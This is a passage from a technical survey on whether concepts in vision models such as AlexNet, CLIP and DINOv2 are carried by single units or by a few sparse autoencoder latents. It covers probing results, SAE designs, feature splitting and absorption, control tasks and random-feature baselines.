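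Human raters checked the automatic labels for units in an AlexNet trained to recognise scenes. In conv-5, they accepted 71% of the automatic labels for interpretable units, compared with 91% of the descriptions written by people. In the first layer, they accepted only 37% of the automatic labels. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017) breaks down the units by type of concept. People could describe 194 of the 256 units in conv-5, and 114 of those responded to objects. In the first layer, they could describe 57 of 96 units, nearly all of which responded to colours or textures. A search for a one-unit probe for "striped" might therefore do better in an early layer than in a late one.

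The number of concepts with their own unit also depends on the layer's width. When Bau and colleagues widened conv-5 from 256 to 768 units and simplified the layers after it, many more concepts gained a detector, while scene classification accuracy fell by half a percentage point. Widening it to 1,024 or 2,048 units made no significant further difference. They suggest that AlexNet may be unable to separate more concepts, or that more detectors would not help it classify scenes.

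This method can't show how many units the remaining concepts need. If no unit passes the threshold for "sheep", the network might represent sheep with two units, with two hundred, or not at all.

### Single filters against learned combinations

Fong and Vedaldi (2018) argued in *Net2Vec* that at least some concepts must involve combinations of units, because a layer usually has far fewer units than there are concepts in complex scenes. To measure how much combinations help, they compared the best single unit with a weighted sum of all the units in the layer on 1,189 of the Broden concepts. The segmentation probe had to mark where the concept was, and the classification probe used each unit's average activation over the image to decide whether the concept was present.

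In conv-5, the combination did at least as well as the best single unit for 76% of concepts in segmentation and 88% in classification. The exceptions are weak evidence for dedicated units. In classification, the combination did worse for 133 concepts, but 103 of these had at most 20 positive training images, so a probe with 256 weights probably overfitted. In segmentation, most of the exceptions had few examples or were objects that covered less than 1% of the image.

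Fong and Vedaldi then kept only the units with the largest weights and retrained the probe. In classification, performance on most types of concept stopped improving by about 50 units, although scenes were close to their best at 15. In segmentation, performance peaked at 8 units for materials and parts, 16 for objects and 128 for colours. The colour result shows that a concept that is simple for people can still be spread across many units in a late layer. Broden has no labelled regions for textures such as "striped", so they appear only in the classification results.

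Some later work has treated one of these numbers as a standard setting. *Local Concept Embeddings for Analysis of Concept Distributions* (2023), for example, includes a version of Net2Vec with 16 non-zero weights as a baseline because 16 worked best for objects. But Fong and Vedaldi doubled the number of units at each step up to 128, so the best number could lie anywhere between 8 and 32. The figure of 16 also comes from one layer of one network, and there is no strong reason to expect the same number in other layers or networks.

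They also found that the best unit for "dog" had no overlap with the dog in many photographs, often because it never reached its threshold there. Bau and colleagues' IoU doesn't show these failures because it adds up areas over all the images, so a few photographs with large overlaps can make up for many with none. The weighted combination found the dog much more consistently.

Concepts often shared units too. One conv-5 unit seemed to respond to the torsos of farm animals and helped detect sheep, horses and cows. Agrawal and colleagues had found little overlap between the 50 most useful units for different classes, but they tested only 20 classes. With more than a thousand concepts and 256 units, some sharing is unavoidable.

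Fong and Vedaldi also compared networks trained in different ways. Combinations of units scored two to four times as high as single units in networks trained on labelled images, and five to six times as high in self-supervised versions of AlexNet, which learned from signals such as sound or motion. This suggests that self-supervised networks spread these concepts over more units, although the ones tested are much older and weaker than DINOv2.

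Larger networks may need fewer units per concept, but the best evidence for this comes from language models. Gurnee and colleagues found that larger language models needed fewer neurons per property on average, although some properties split into narrower ones and many did not change.

### What a rotation changes

As described earlier, a random rotation of the activations removed 80% of the concept detectors in AlexNet's conv-5. Bau and colleagues also tried partial rotations and found that the number of detectors fell as the rotation increased. Before 2017, it was not clear that single units deserved special attention, because earlier work had found that random combinations of units looked just as interpretable. If that were true in general, rotating the activations would have left the number of detectors about the same.

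The same operation has no effect on a dense linear probe. Let h be the activations, w the probe's weights and Q a rotation matrix. Because a rotation preserves dot products,

w·h = (Qw)·(Qh).

A probe with weights Qw on the rotated activations therefore gives every image the same score as the original probe. A penalty on the squared weights is also the same for both probes, because w and Qw have the same Euclidean length. But w and Qw can have very different numbers of non-zero entries.

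Suppose one of 256 units tracks stripes perfectly, so that w has a single non-zero weight. After a random rotation, Qw has 256 non-zero weights, most of them small. A dense probe still detects stripes perfectly because it can combine all the units, but a one-unit probe loses most of the signal. If the units are uncorrelated and vary equally, the best single rotated unit captures only about 4% of the variance in the original stripe unit, and the best five capture about 13%. Capturing 90% takes more than 110 units.

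A sparse probe's score therefore depends on both the model and the basis. If a one-unit probe for "striped" scores 0.9 on one model and 0.5 on another, the second model may hold the same information in different coordinates. Such differences may arise in ordinary training. Bau and colleagues found that batch normalization, a common technique that rescales activations during training, greatly reduced the number of detectors in AlexNet, while accuracy rose from 50.0% to 50.5%. They suspect that batch normalization lets the network rotate its axes more easily during training.

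A network's own basis is still not arbitrary. *The Spotlight Resonance Method* (2025) provides evidence that the activation function helps determine which directions matter. When the usual activation function was replaced with ones that favour other directions, the activations clustered around those directions instead of the units. *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations* (2023) describes a related test on a small image classifier with 92% accuracy. After a random rotation of its representation, accuracy fell significantly despite retraining. In principle, the next layer could have absorbed the rotation by changing its weights, as the equation above shows, but retraining did not find that solution.

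A network's own units can be better than random directions without being the best available. The clearest measurements are again from language models. *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026) matched each unit in one model to the most similar unit in another and measured how well their activations agreed on new sentences. The average correlation was 0.27 with the original units and 0.25 after a random rotation, a small difference that appeared in all 12 pairs of models. The original units also matched linguistic properties better than rotated ones did. However, a rotation optimized for the comparison did better than both, so a method that searches for better coordinates could improve on the original units.

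### Training CLIP to have sparse units

Changing how the model is trained can give better coordinates. CLIP's final image and text vectors are a natural place to try this, because the standard training objective depends only on the cosine similarity between them. Applying the same rotation to all the image and text vectors leaves every similarity unchanged, so the objective has the same value in any rotated set of coordinates.

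In *Sparse CLIP*, Qin, Venhoff and colleagues (2026) added a ReLU to CLIP's final layer and widened its output from 768 units to 55,296. They kept the rest of the training objective almost the same, but limited the factor by which CLIP multiplies its similarities during training, because a lower limit produced sparser vectors.

The ReLU encourages sparsity because CLIP's training lowers the similarity between mismatched images and captions. The ReLU leaves no negative entries, so two vectors have a similarity of zero only if no unit is active in both. Reducing the similarity between a photograph of a zebra and a caption about a kitchen therefore encourages the model to use different units for the two. The extra width gives it enough units to do this.

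Smaller experiments showed that both the ReLU and the extra width were necessary. Without the ReLU, every unit stayed active however wide the layer was. Adding the ReLU without widening the layer reduced accuracy. Qin and colleagues also tried an L1 penalty and a TopK rule, both common in sparse autoencoders, but these gave much lower accuracy. They suggest that these methods force the vectors to become sparse too early in training, whereas the ReLU lets sparsity develop gradually.

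The full-size models learned from 2.2 billion image-text pairs. The table compares an ordinary CLIP model with two sparse ones. Sparse+ is the sparse model with the lower limit on similarities. In zero-shot classification, the model picks the class whose written name is closest to the image, without training on those classes. In retrieval, it has to find the right photograph for a caption.

| Measure | Ordinary CLIP | Sparse | Sparse+ |
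|---|---|---|---|
| Share of units active | 100% | 0.66% | 0.47% |
| Zero-shot accuracy, average of six datasets | 75.1% | 75.6% | 75.1% |
| Zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet | 78.0% | 77.1% | 77.0% |
| Retrieval, correct photograph ranked first | 45.5% | 43.7% | 41.8% |

Classification hardly changed, but retrieval got worse. Qin and colleagues suspect that the sparse models concentrate on the main subject of a photograph, while the captions in the retrieval test often mention several. The sparse models also have 14% more parameters in the image encoder, so it is unclear whether the small gains in average accuracy come from sparsity or the extra parameters.

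The percentages of active units exaggerate the change for a single image. An ImageNet photograph activates about 470 units in the Sparse model and 340 in Sparse+, compared with 768 in the ordinary model. The main difference is that each photograph activates a different small part of a much larger set of units, so an individual unit can be far more selective.

Qin and colleagues measured interpretability with a score called Clarity, the average similarity between images that activate the same unit, computed with OpenAI's original CLIP. On ImageNet, Clarity was 0.55 for Sparse and 0.56 for Sparse+, compared with 0.52 for two public sparse autoencoders and 0.49 for the whole dataset. One of those autoencoders was built on a smaller CLIP model, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training method. Clarity also doesn't measure whether a unit matches a concept that people would name.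 A unit for outdoor scenes with animals could score well without matching any label. Qin and colleagues did not train k-sparse probes, so it remains untested whether "striped" needs fewer units in these models than in ordinary CLIP.

Their intervention experiments come closer to an answer. They connected Sparse+ to a language model that answers questions about images, then changed the values of a few units. Turning off the units most associated with "dog" and boosting those for "cat" made the language model describe a dog as a cat. In a test on 50,000 ImageNet photographs, changing one or two units per concept was enough to shift the answers towards a randomly chosen label with little risk of garbled text. Changing more units had a larger effect, but often corrupted the answers when the changes were strong. These results are causal evidence that the language model uses those units.

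The main drawback is that the method requires training a new model from scratch. The new model's units do not explain what happens inside the CLIP models people already use.

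## Do sparse autoencoder features capture a concept with fewer features?

There are good reasons to expect a probe to need fewer SAE latents than units, but the largest vision experiment compares SAEs only with one another, so it doesn't test this directly. In that experiment, one latent often carried much of the information about a category, and four more usually added a moderate amount. In language models, researchers have compared SAE probes with strong alternatives and found no consistent gain in accuracy.

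### How one latent can do the work of many units

Suppose CLIP's residual stream represents "striped" as a direction v with a small component along each of its 768 units. A one-unit probe reads only one of those components. An SAE latent has an encoder weight for every unit, so if training aligns those weights with v, the latent combines the evidence for stripes from all of them.

A one-latent probe can therefore depend on as many units as a dense probe. Training a dense probe fits 768 weights to the labels, while training a one-latent probe selects one of perhaps 12,288 sets of weights that the SAE learned without labels. That choice is less than 14 bits of information, so it leaves little room to tailor the probe to a concept. If the probe still does well on new images, the SAE must have found a direction close to stripes on its own.

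The code needs to be long because of superposition. In the pentagon example, the five properties can each have their own coordinate with five latents, but not with two units. Sparsity favors this arrangement because an input with one property can then be described with one active latent.

The encoder's ReLU and bias also filter out interference. In the pentagon, a neighbouring property that is fully present contributes about 0.31 along v. With a bias of −0.4, the latent is 0.6 when stripes are present and 0 when only the neighbouring property is.

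This filtering happens on each patch before pooling, which can change how images rank. For example, the striped tie from earlier covers four of 196 patches, while another photograph has the neighbouring property on every patch. Averaged over patches, the raw signal along v is 0.02 for the tie and 0.31 for the other photograph, so the wrong image ranks first. The latent averages 0.012 for the tie and 0 for the other photograph, so the tie correctly ranks first.

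### How the main designs differ

All of the designs rebuild activations from a few atoms, but they decide differently which latents may be active.

A ReLU SAE uses the L1 penalty given earlier. The number of active latents can vary from patch to patch, but the penalty also shrinks the values of latents that should be active.

**TopK** keeps the K largest latents for each input, so a patch of blank wall gets as many as a patch of crowded kitchen. **BatchTopK** applies the limit across a whole batch, so K is the average number per input. Suppose K is 2 and the candidate values are 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.1 for the kitchen patch, and 0.6, 0.05, 0.04 and 0.02 for the wall patch. TopK keeps 0.9 and 0.8 for the kitchen and 0.6 and 0.05 for the wall. BatchTopK keeps the four largest values overall, three from the kitchen and one from the wall.

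A **Matryoshka** SAE puts its latents in a fixed order and trains several nested dictionaries at once. For example, it might train the first 1,000 latents, the first 3,000, and all 12,288 to each reconstruct the activations without the later latents. This encourages the early latents to represent broad, common patterns.

**Matching pursuit** (MP-SAE) chooses latents one at a time. It finds the atom that best matches the activation, subtracts that atom's contribution, and repeats on what remains. This helps when atoms overlap. Suppose an activation equals atom A, and atom B has a cosine similarity of 0.8 with A. An encoder that compares the activation with each atom separately gives A the value 1 and B the value 0.8. Matching pursuit selects A and subtracts it, which leaves no remainder, so B stays at zero.

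Choi and colleagues measured how much accuracy a single encoder pass can lose. They built artificial activations from 3,072 known atoms and trained a ReLU SAE on them. The SAE recovered the atoms almost perfectly, but its latent values correlated with the true ones at only 0.83. Keeping the same atoms but optimizing the values for each input raised the correlation to 0.98. Their method, ConSDL, optimizes the values this way throughout training, mainly to make dictionaries agree better across random starts. They also tested iSAE, a variant of TopK whose latents can be negative as well as positive.

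### Results on six image datasets

Choi and colleagues trained all seven designs on ImageNet activations of CLIP ViT-B/16 and DINOv2-B/14, using both class and patch tokens from about 1.2 million images. They ran the one-versus-rest probes described earlier on the full validation or test sets of six datasets. The table gives AUPRC averaged over the six datasets and three training runs, for dictionaries of 12,288 latents with about 128 active at a time.

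| SAE design | CLIP, one latent | CLIP, five latents | DINOv2, one latent | DINOv2, five latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.53 |
| TopK | 0.46 | 0.53 | 0.43 | 0.53 |
| BatchTopK | 0.45 | 0.52 | 0.43 | 0.53 |
| Matryoshka | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.42 | 0.51 |
| Matching pursuit | 0.49 | 0.57 | 0.44 | 0.54 |
| iSAE | 0.24 | 0.50 | 0.24 | 0.47 |
| ConSDL | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.44 | 0.50 |

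Apart from iSAE, the designs differ little, especially on DINOv2. The best single latents already reach roughly 80 to 95% of the five-latent score.

The scoring method may explain much of iSAE's poor one-latent result, though the researchers did not test this. With one latent, the probe uses the absolute value of the activation as its score, so a latent that is strongly positive for zebras and strongly negative for kitchens gives both high scores. With five latents, the researchers fit a logistic regression to the signed values, which can tell the two apart, and iSAE's score on CLIP doubles to 0.50.

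The averages also hide large differences between datasets:

| Dataset | CLIP, TopK: one / five | CLIP, matching pursuit: one / five | DINOv2, TopK: one / five |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (1,000 object classes) | 0.31 / 0.34 | 0.42 / 0.45 | 0.31 / 0.39 |
| SUN397 (397 scenes) | 0.36 / 0.44 | 0.40 / 0.49 | 0.32 / 0.44 |
| Food-101 (101 dishes) | 0.46 / 0.51 | 0.47 / 0.56 | 0.37 / 0.48 |
| DTD (47 textures) | 0.48 / 0.59 | 0.48 / 0.62 | 0.52 / 0.69 |
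| Caltech-256 (256 object classes) | 0.69 / 0.74 | 0.77 / 0.82 | 0.69 / 0.78 |

ImageNet has the lowest scores, even though the dictionaries were trained on ImageNet photographs. This is probably mainly because it has many similar categories, such as dog breeds, while most of Caltech-256's categories are easier to tell apart. ImageNet also has the lowest chance level of the six datasets, at 0.001.

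Textures gain the most from extra latents. On DINOv2, four more latents raise the TopK score by 0.17 for textures but only 0.08 for ImageNet objects. A texture such as "striped" appears on many kinds of surface, so several latents may each cover some of those surfaces.

The sixth dataset, RAF-DB, contains faces showing seven emotions. Probes using five TopK latents scored 0.52 on CLIP and 0.40 on DINOv2. Chance averages about 0.14, so the DINOv2 probes do less than three times as well as guessing, compared with about 300 times for a single latent on ImageNet.

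Making the dictionary larger had little effect. A TopK dictionary on CLIP with 3,072 latents, about 32 of them active, had a one-latent average of 0.45, compared with 0.46 for the largest dictionary. Matching pursuit benefited more, as its one-latent ImageNet score rose from 0.28 to 0.42. The number of active latents grew along with the dictionary, so these comparisons can't separate the two effects.

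Choi and colleagues did not score the models' raw units, a dense probe or an untrained SAE, so it is unclear how much of each score comes from the SAE. A score of 0.46 with one latent would be impressive if the best raw unit scored 0.10, but much less so if it scored 0.40. They also don't specify how they combined the patches into one value per image, which makes the results harder to compare with other work.

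### Comparisons with the original activations

Kantamneni and colleagues included strong baselines, but they studied language models. Their 113 tasks included predicting whether a name belongs to a basketball player and whether a headline made the front page. The SAE probes used 16 or 128 latents from public dictionaries for Gemma-2-9B, the largest of which had about a million latents. The baselines could use the full activations and included logistic regression, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and small neural networks.

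As described earlier, adding SAE probes to this set of methods slightly lowered the average score when training data were plentiful and balanced. Kantamneni and colleagues expected SAEs to do better in harder conditions, where a short list of meaningful latents might protect a probe from accidental patterns. They tested four:

- **Scarce data:** they trained on between 2 and 1,024 examples.
- **Imbalance:** they varied the share of positives from 5% to 95%.
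- **Label noise:** they flipped up to half of the training labels.
- **Shifted data:** they tested on changed inputs, such as text in another language or cartoon characters in place of historical figures.

SAE probes did not meaningfully improve average performance in the first three conditions. On the eight tasks with shifted data, they often did worse than logistic regression.

One of those tasks was to detect the phrase "living room" in English sentences, with a test on text in other languages. The eight selected latents included one for mentions of living rooms, but also one for objects and materials in scientific experiments. When the researchers kept only the latent that a language model judged most relevant, AUROC on the other languages rose by 0.024. So a selection rule can choose latents that correlate with the concept only by accident, even when each latent has a readable description.

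These results are good evidence against using current SAEs simply to build more accurate classifiers. They are weaker evidence on whether SAEs concentrate information, because no baseline was limited to 16 raw units. If 16 latents score slightly below a probe that uses the whole activation, the concept is still fairly concentrated in the SAE's code. However, Kantamneni and colleagues cite some contrary evidence from Chaudhary and Geiger (2024), who found that neurons separated geographic facts better than SAE latents did.

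In *Position*, Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) accept the negative results but argue that those results concern the wrong kind of task. Probing starts from a concept someone has already chosen, and many methods can detect a known concept well. They think SAEs are more useful for finding concepts that nobody thought to look for. Their examples include finding which concepts predict how many clicks a headline gets, or which ones a language model represents while it does addition. The answers may be familiar ideas, such as surprise, but the researcher didn't know in advance which ones mattered.

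They also offer a reason for the weak probing results: an SAE's code is computed from the original activations, so it can't contain more information about a concept than those activations do. This limit doesn't fully explain why an SAE probe does worse than a linear one. A linear probe can't use all the information in the activations, and the SAE's nonlinearity could make some of it easier to use. In Olson and colleagues' vision experiments, a dense linear classifier did slightly better on DINOv2's SAE code than on the original activations.

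The distinction between detection and discovery is useful for vision too. In the sea turtle example, a researcher who doesn't suspect that the images mostly show beaches has no reason to train a beach probe, but an SAE might reveal a beach latent that is active on most of the images. *Discover-then-Name* (2024) uses SAEs for this kind of discovery. Its method trains an SAE on CLIP activations without labels, then names the latents using CLIP's text encoder and a large vocabulary. The named latents become the inputs to a concept bottleneck model, a classifier that bases its decisions on concepts people can read. Earlier bottleneck models needed someone to list the concepts beforehand.

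Probes are still needed after a sparse autoencoder finds a latent, because the latent's name may be wrong or too broad. A researcher can test the name by collecting labelled images and checking whether the latent separates them. Even if no latent scores well for "striped", the dictionary may still be useful for finding other concepts.

*The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* compared the best single latent for each class with a dense linear probe on the same DINOv2 patch activations. It evaluated 150 classes, such as grass, ceiling and car, from ADE20K, a dataset of scene images with every pixel labelled by people. Each dictionary had 3,072 latents, with about 16 active per patch.

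A latent counted as detecting a class on every patch where its value was above zero. The researchers computed the F1 of each latent over the patches, took the best latent for each class, and divided its F1 by that of the dense probe:

normalized F1 = average over classes of (F1 of the best latent / F1 of the dense probe).

A single latent from a standard TopK SAE achieved, on average, 57.5% of the dense probe's F1 score. The average was 55.9% for BatchTopK and 50.5% for a ReLU SAE. These averages cover only classes on which the dense probe's F1 was above 0.6.

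These figures somewhat favor the latents, because the researchers choose the best latent by its score on the evaluation images themselves and count only images that contain the class, so false alarms on other images have no effect. However, the threshold of zero may penalize latents that often fire weakly, since the researchers did not fit a better one. The experiment shows that a dense probe can locate these classes much better than one latent can, but it does not score the best single unit or compare equal numbers of units and latents.

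### Why a concept can need several latents

One reason is feature splitting, in which several narrower latents divide up a single human concept. Suppose a dictionary has no general dog latent, but has m latents for equally common types of dog, each of which fires on every dog of its type and nothing else. The best single latent has a precision of 1 and a recall of 1/m, so its F1 is

2 × (1/m) / (1 + 1/m) = 2 / (m + 1).

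If an SAE has a separate latent for each of several equally common types of dog, a probe that uses one latent to detect all dogs would have an F1 of 0.67 with two types and 0.33 with five. A probe that uses all five latents would have an F1 of 1. The one-latent score would be low because the label covers every type and each latent covers only one, even though the SAE represents dogs well.

In an example from Choi and colleagues, a ConSDL dictionary of 3,072 latents for CLIP had one latent for golden retrievers. In a dictionary four times as large, that latent corresponded to six, which responded to features such as fur, tails, muzzle shapes and puppies. But for any two of the six, between 32% and 50% of the images that activated at least one activated both.

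A larger dictionary doesn't always cause splitting. ReLU and TopK SAEs kept a nearly identical retriever latent at both dictionary sizes. Among latents that recurred across training runs, 45 to 55% of ConSDL's latents in the small dictionary had at least two close counterparts in the large one, compared with 12 to 37% for ReLU. These ranges cover the two vision and two language models.

Splitting a concept across several latents also doesn't necessarily lower its one-latent score. ConSDL had the best one-latent average on CLIP, 0.52, perhaps because a latent for golden fur still fires on most golden retrievers. Its score rose by only 0.03 with five latents, possibly because the selection rule chose redundant ones.

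A second reason is absorption, which Chanin and colleagues named in work on language models. It occurs when a specific latent replaces a general latent on some of the inputs where the general concept is present. Suppose the activation for a golden retriever is D + G, where D is a direction for dogs, G is a direction for what distinguishes the breed, and the two are perpendicular with length 1. With separate atoms for D and G, the code uses two latents with the value 1, for an L1 penalty of 2. With a single unit-length atom along D + G, it uses one latent with the value √2, for a penalty of about 1.41. Both codes reconstruct the activation perfectly, so training favours the one with the lower penalty.

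The general dog latent then doesn't activate on golden retrievers but still activates on poodles. A one-latent probe for "dog" therefore misses an entire breed, even though the latent looks like a general dog detector. Adding the golden retriever latent to the probe fixes this. TopK also encourages absorption, because combining D and G frees one of the K active latents to represent another feature. If nearly all the positives that a probe misses belong to one subtype, another latent has probably absorbed that subtype.

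The Matryoshka design is partly an attempt to prevent absorption. Its early latents must rebuild the activations without help from the later ones, so an early dog latent must also activate on golden retrievers, even if a later latent is specific to them. But in the vision experiments, Matryoshka had the second-lowest average score, above only iSAE, on three of the four measures in the table above, and the lowest on CLIP with five latents. Choi and colleagues didn't measure absorption, so the design may have reduced it while making other things worse. Broad latents are also a poor match for fine categories such as dog breeds.

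The third reason, fragmentation, is specific to images. A latent for grass may fire on some patches of a lawn but miss others, where different latents fire instead. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* traces this partly to the training loss, which treats every patch separately and ignores where the patches are in the image. The loss therefore doesn't reward an SAE for using one latent across the whole lawn, even though neighbouring patches usually show the same thing.

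The researchers built a variant called Spatial-SAE, which splits each patch's code into two parts. The smooth part, s_i, is an estimate from the neighbouring patches, and the second part encodes whatever the smooth part fails to explain, such as edges and small objects. Training adds a penalty proportional to

Σ ‖s_i − s_j‖²,

summed over pairs of nearby patches i and j. If all the patches of a lawn use the same latent with the same value, this penalty is zero. If they alternate between two latents, it is large. A second penalty pushes the local part the other way, so that it handles detail instead of broad regions.

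With 16 active latents per patch, Spatial-SAE raised the TopK normalized F1 from 57.5% to 65.4% and also improved the scores of the other three designs tested. The codes also followed the labelled regions more closely. When the researchers retrained the SAEs on COCO-Stuff with the same settings, normalized F1 rose by 1.4 to 7.1 points. In a separate test with a simpler encoder, adding the penalties to an otherwise identical two-part SAE raised normalized F1 by a median of 6.5 points. At least some of the fragmentation therefore comes from SAE training rather than from the vision model.

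Spatial-SAE gives up some reconstruction accuracy to achieve this. The table shows how normalized F1 and R², the share of the variation in the activations that the SAE recovers, change as the number of active latents grows.

| Active latents per patch | TopK: R² | TopK: normalized F1 | Spatial TopK: R² | Spatial TopK: normalized F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 61.1% | 58.0% | 45.1% | 67.0% |
| 16 | 70.4% | 57.5% | 52.4% | 65.4% |
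| 32 | 78.1% | 56.1% | 57.5% | 63.0% |
| 64 | 83.3% | 52.6% | 61.1% | 61.0% |
| 128 | 87.3% | 48.3% | 64.9% | 58.9% |
| 256 | 91.2% | 48.0% | 69.1% | 57.3% |

Spatial-SAE is clearly ahead in every row, but much of its advantage disappears when the two methods reconstruct equally well. With 256 active latents, it has about the same R² and normalized F1 as an ordinary TopK SAE with 16. The researchers argue that reconstruction is the wrong target, because the dictionary that reconstructs best may use latents with several unrelated meanings. That is reasonable if the goal is to find readable features, but an SAE that recovers only half the variation may miss concepts the model uses.

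The table also shows that a single latent matches a class less well as more latents become active, but Kantamneni and colleagues found that their probes did better with denser codes. The two results are compatible because a denser code preserves more information, and a probe with 16 or 128 latents can combine information across them, while a one-latent probe can't. The best SAE for a sparse probe may therefore depend on k, the number of latents the probe uses.

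Labels for whole images can hide fragmentation, so a latent can get a high one-latent score on ImageNet or DTD even if it covers only part of each object or surface. For example, if a grass latent fires on only half of a lawn, its maximum over the patches can still be high, and the probe correctly detects grass, but the latent would do badly at marking where the grass is.

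## Does a high score show that the model encodes the concept?

A high score on new images shows that the chosen features predict a label in one dataset. A researcher has to rule out other explanations before concluding that the model encodes a concept such as stripes. The features may respond to something that usually accompanies stripes, or the images without stripes may be too easy to distinguish from those with them. Any large enough set of features may also contain a few that score well. A low score is ambiguous too, because a model can encode a concept in a form that a short list of features doesn't capture.

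### Correlated cues and easy negatives

In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) matched SAE latents to the object labels in COCO, a collection of everyday scenes. The latent that best matched "sports ball" seems to respond to tennis in general. The four images that activated it most all related to tennis, but one showed no ball. Balls and tennis courts appear together so often that the labels can hardly separate them.

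Easy negatives have a similar effect, as in the example of the general dog feature and the cars. They also complicate comparisons between datasets. Choi and colleagues found higher one-latent scores on Caltech-256 than on Food-101, but this doesn't show that CLIP encodes objects more compactly than dishes, because every negative in Food-101 is another dish and so is harder to tell from the positives.

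### Control tasks with random labels

A flexible probe can also score well by memorising. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this in language models. The real task was to predict each word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they gave each distinct word a random tag from the same 45 part-of-speech tags and used it wherever the word appeared. These random tags have no linguistic meaning, so a probe can learn them only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

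| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, first layer | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, first layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Linear, second layer | 96.6% | 65.2% | 31.4 |

Adding a hidden layer to the probe raised its accuracy on the real task by 0.1 points, to 97.3%, and its accuracy on the control task by more than 21 points. The 97.3% is therefore much weaker evidence about ELMo than the linear probe's 97.2%. The control task also changes the comparison between layers. Probes on ELMo's first layer are slightly more accurate, but Hewitt and Liang suggest that this may be because word identity is easier to read there. Similarly, a layer in a vision model could score higher for "striped" because zebras and tigers are easier to recognise from it.

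Studies of vision-language models have used a simpler control, shuffling the labels across images. *Response Wide Shut?* (2025) did this for object recognition, dog breeds, counting and spatial relations, and the probes did poorly on the shuffled labels, as they should. *To See or To Please* (2026) assigned random labels to 1,000 hidden states from each of three models and found that accuracy was at chance in every layer.

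These controls are weaker than the original, in which words recur and a probe can reuse their memorised tags on the test set. A photograph normally appears only once, so memorising its random label doesn't help with new photographs, and even a very flexible probe should score at chance on them. Shuffling the labels therefore mainly helps detect mistakes in the procedure, such as using test images to select features.

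A closer equivalent for vision would give each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes a random "yes" or "no" label that all its images share. A dense probe on 768 units could probably learn many of these labels, because a linear classifier can separate almost any random split of 1,000 points in 768 dimensions, and the class averages are 1,000 such points. A five-latent probe could not, because choosing five of 12,288 latents conveys about 61 bits and the weights add a little more, but the random labels contain 1,000 bits. This supports the argument of Gurnee and colleagues that sparse probes have little room to memorise.

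However, selectivity depends on the model's representation as well as the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) repeated a control task on a language model with random weights and found that control accuracy dropped substantially. If the control measured only the probe's ability to memorise, changing the model should have made little difference. Low selectivity can therefore mean that the representation makes individual words easy to recognise. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) also argues that giving each word one fixed random tag can produce a fairly trivial task that looks nothing like language.

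Random labels can also test for a specific confound. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to separate successful from unsuccessful hidden states in language models' chains of reasoning. States from earlier positions succeeded more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. One control therefore shuffled labels only among states at the same position, which preserved each position's success rate. The real probes beat this control in all 50 cases at the main layers, by an average of 0.28 AUROC in one model and 0.26 in the other.

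The same method would work for the sea turtles that usually appear on beaches. Suppose a test set has 100 turtle photographs, 75 of them on beaches, and 900 others, 100 of them on beaches. A feature that detects only beaches would have an AUROC of about 0.82 for "turtle". Shuffling the turtle labels among the beach photographs, and separately among the rest, leaves 75 of the 100 positives on beaches, so the beach feature still scores 0.82 and its selectivity is zero. A perfect turtle detector would score 1.0, which is 0.18 above this control. The method requires background labels, so it can only test for confounds that someone has already thought of.

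### How well random features do

The lucky scores described earlier, which come from searching thousands of unrelated latents, fall to chance level on new images. But a random feature can also carry real information about a concept, and then its score stays high on new images.

Suppose one direction in a 768-dimensional layer separates striped from unstriped images with 98% accuracy, and the activations vary equally in every direction. A typical random direction overlaps slightly with the stripe direction and would classify about 52% of new images correctly. The best of 12,288 random directions would get about 61%, which is consistently better than guessing, even though its cosine similarity with the stripe direction is only about 0.14.

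A fair baseline therefore has to include the search for the best latent. *SPARC* (2025), a method for training SAEs that can be compared across models, reports the loss of the best single latent for each of 432 Open Images labels. It notes that all the average losses are below 0.69, the loss from always predicting 50% when half the images are positive. This baseline is easy to beat when a label is rare. If 1% of the images were positive, always predicting 1% would give a loss of 0.056, and the best of thousands of random latents would do slightly better.

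Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested this kind of baseline on language models. They trained SAEs on Gemma-2-2B but froze or constrained some of the randomly initialized weights. In the frozen-decoder version, the atoms stay random while the encoder learns. A softer version lets each atom move, but keeps its cosine similarity with its starting point at 0.8 or more. The frozen-encoder version fixes the latents' encoder directions, so training changes only their thresholds and the decoder.

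The table shows probe accuracy for BatchTopK SAEs with 73,728 latents, about 160 of them active at a time. Guessing gives 0.50.

| Random part | Layer 12, one latent | Layer 12, five latents | Layer 19, one latent | Layer 19, five latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (fully trained) | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.806 | 0.900 |
| Decoder | 0.669 | 0.768 | 0.709 | 0.829 |
| Decoder, fitted to the activations' covariance | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.730 | 0.818 |
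| Decoder, small changes allowed | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.758 | 0.823 |
| Encoder | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.722 | 0.812 |

At layer 12, one latent from the SAE with a frozen random decoder scored 0.669, compared with 0.721 for the fully trained SAE. The latent from the frozen-decoder SAE had about three quarters of the trained SAE's advantage over guessing at layer 12, and about two thirds at layer 19. Drawing the random atoms to match the covariance of real activations narrowed the layer 12 gap, and the remaining difference was not statistically significant with three training runs.

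Freezing the decoder is a weaker test than it sounds, because the probe uses the output of the encoder, which was still trained. The frozen encoder is closer to a set of random features. At layer 12, its accuracy was lower than the trained SAE's by 0.083 with one latent and 0.118 with five. Training does improve the latents, but a one-latent accuracy of 0.72 is not impressive when random directions reach 0.64.

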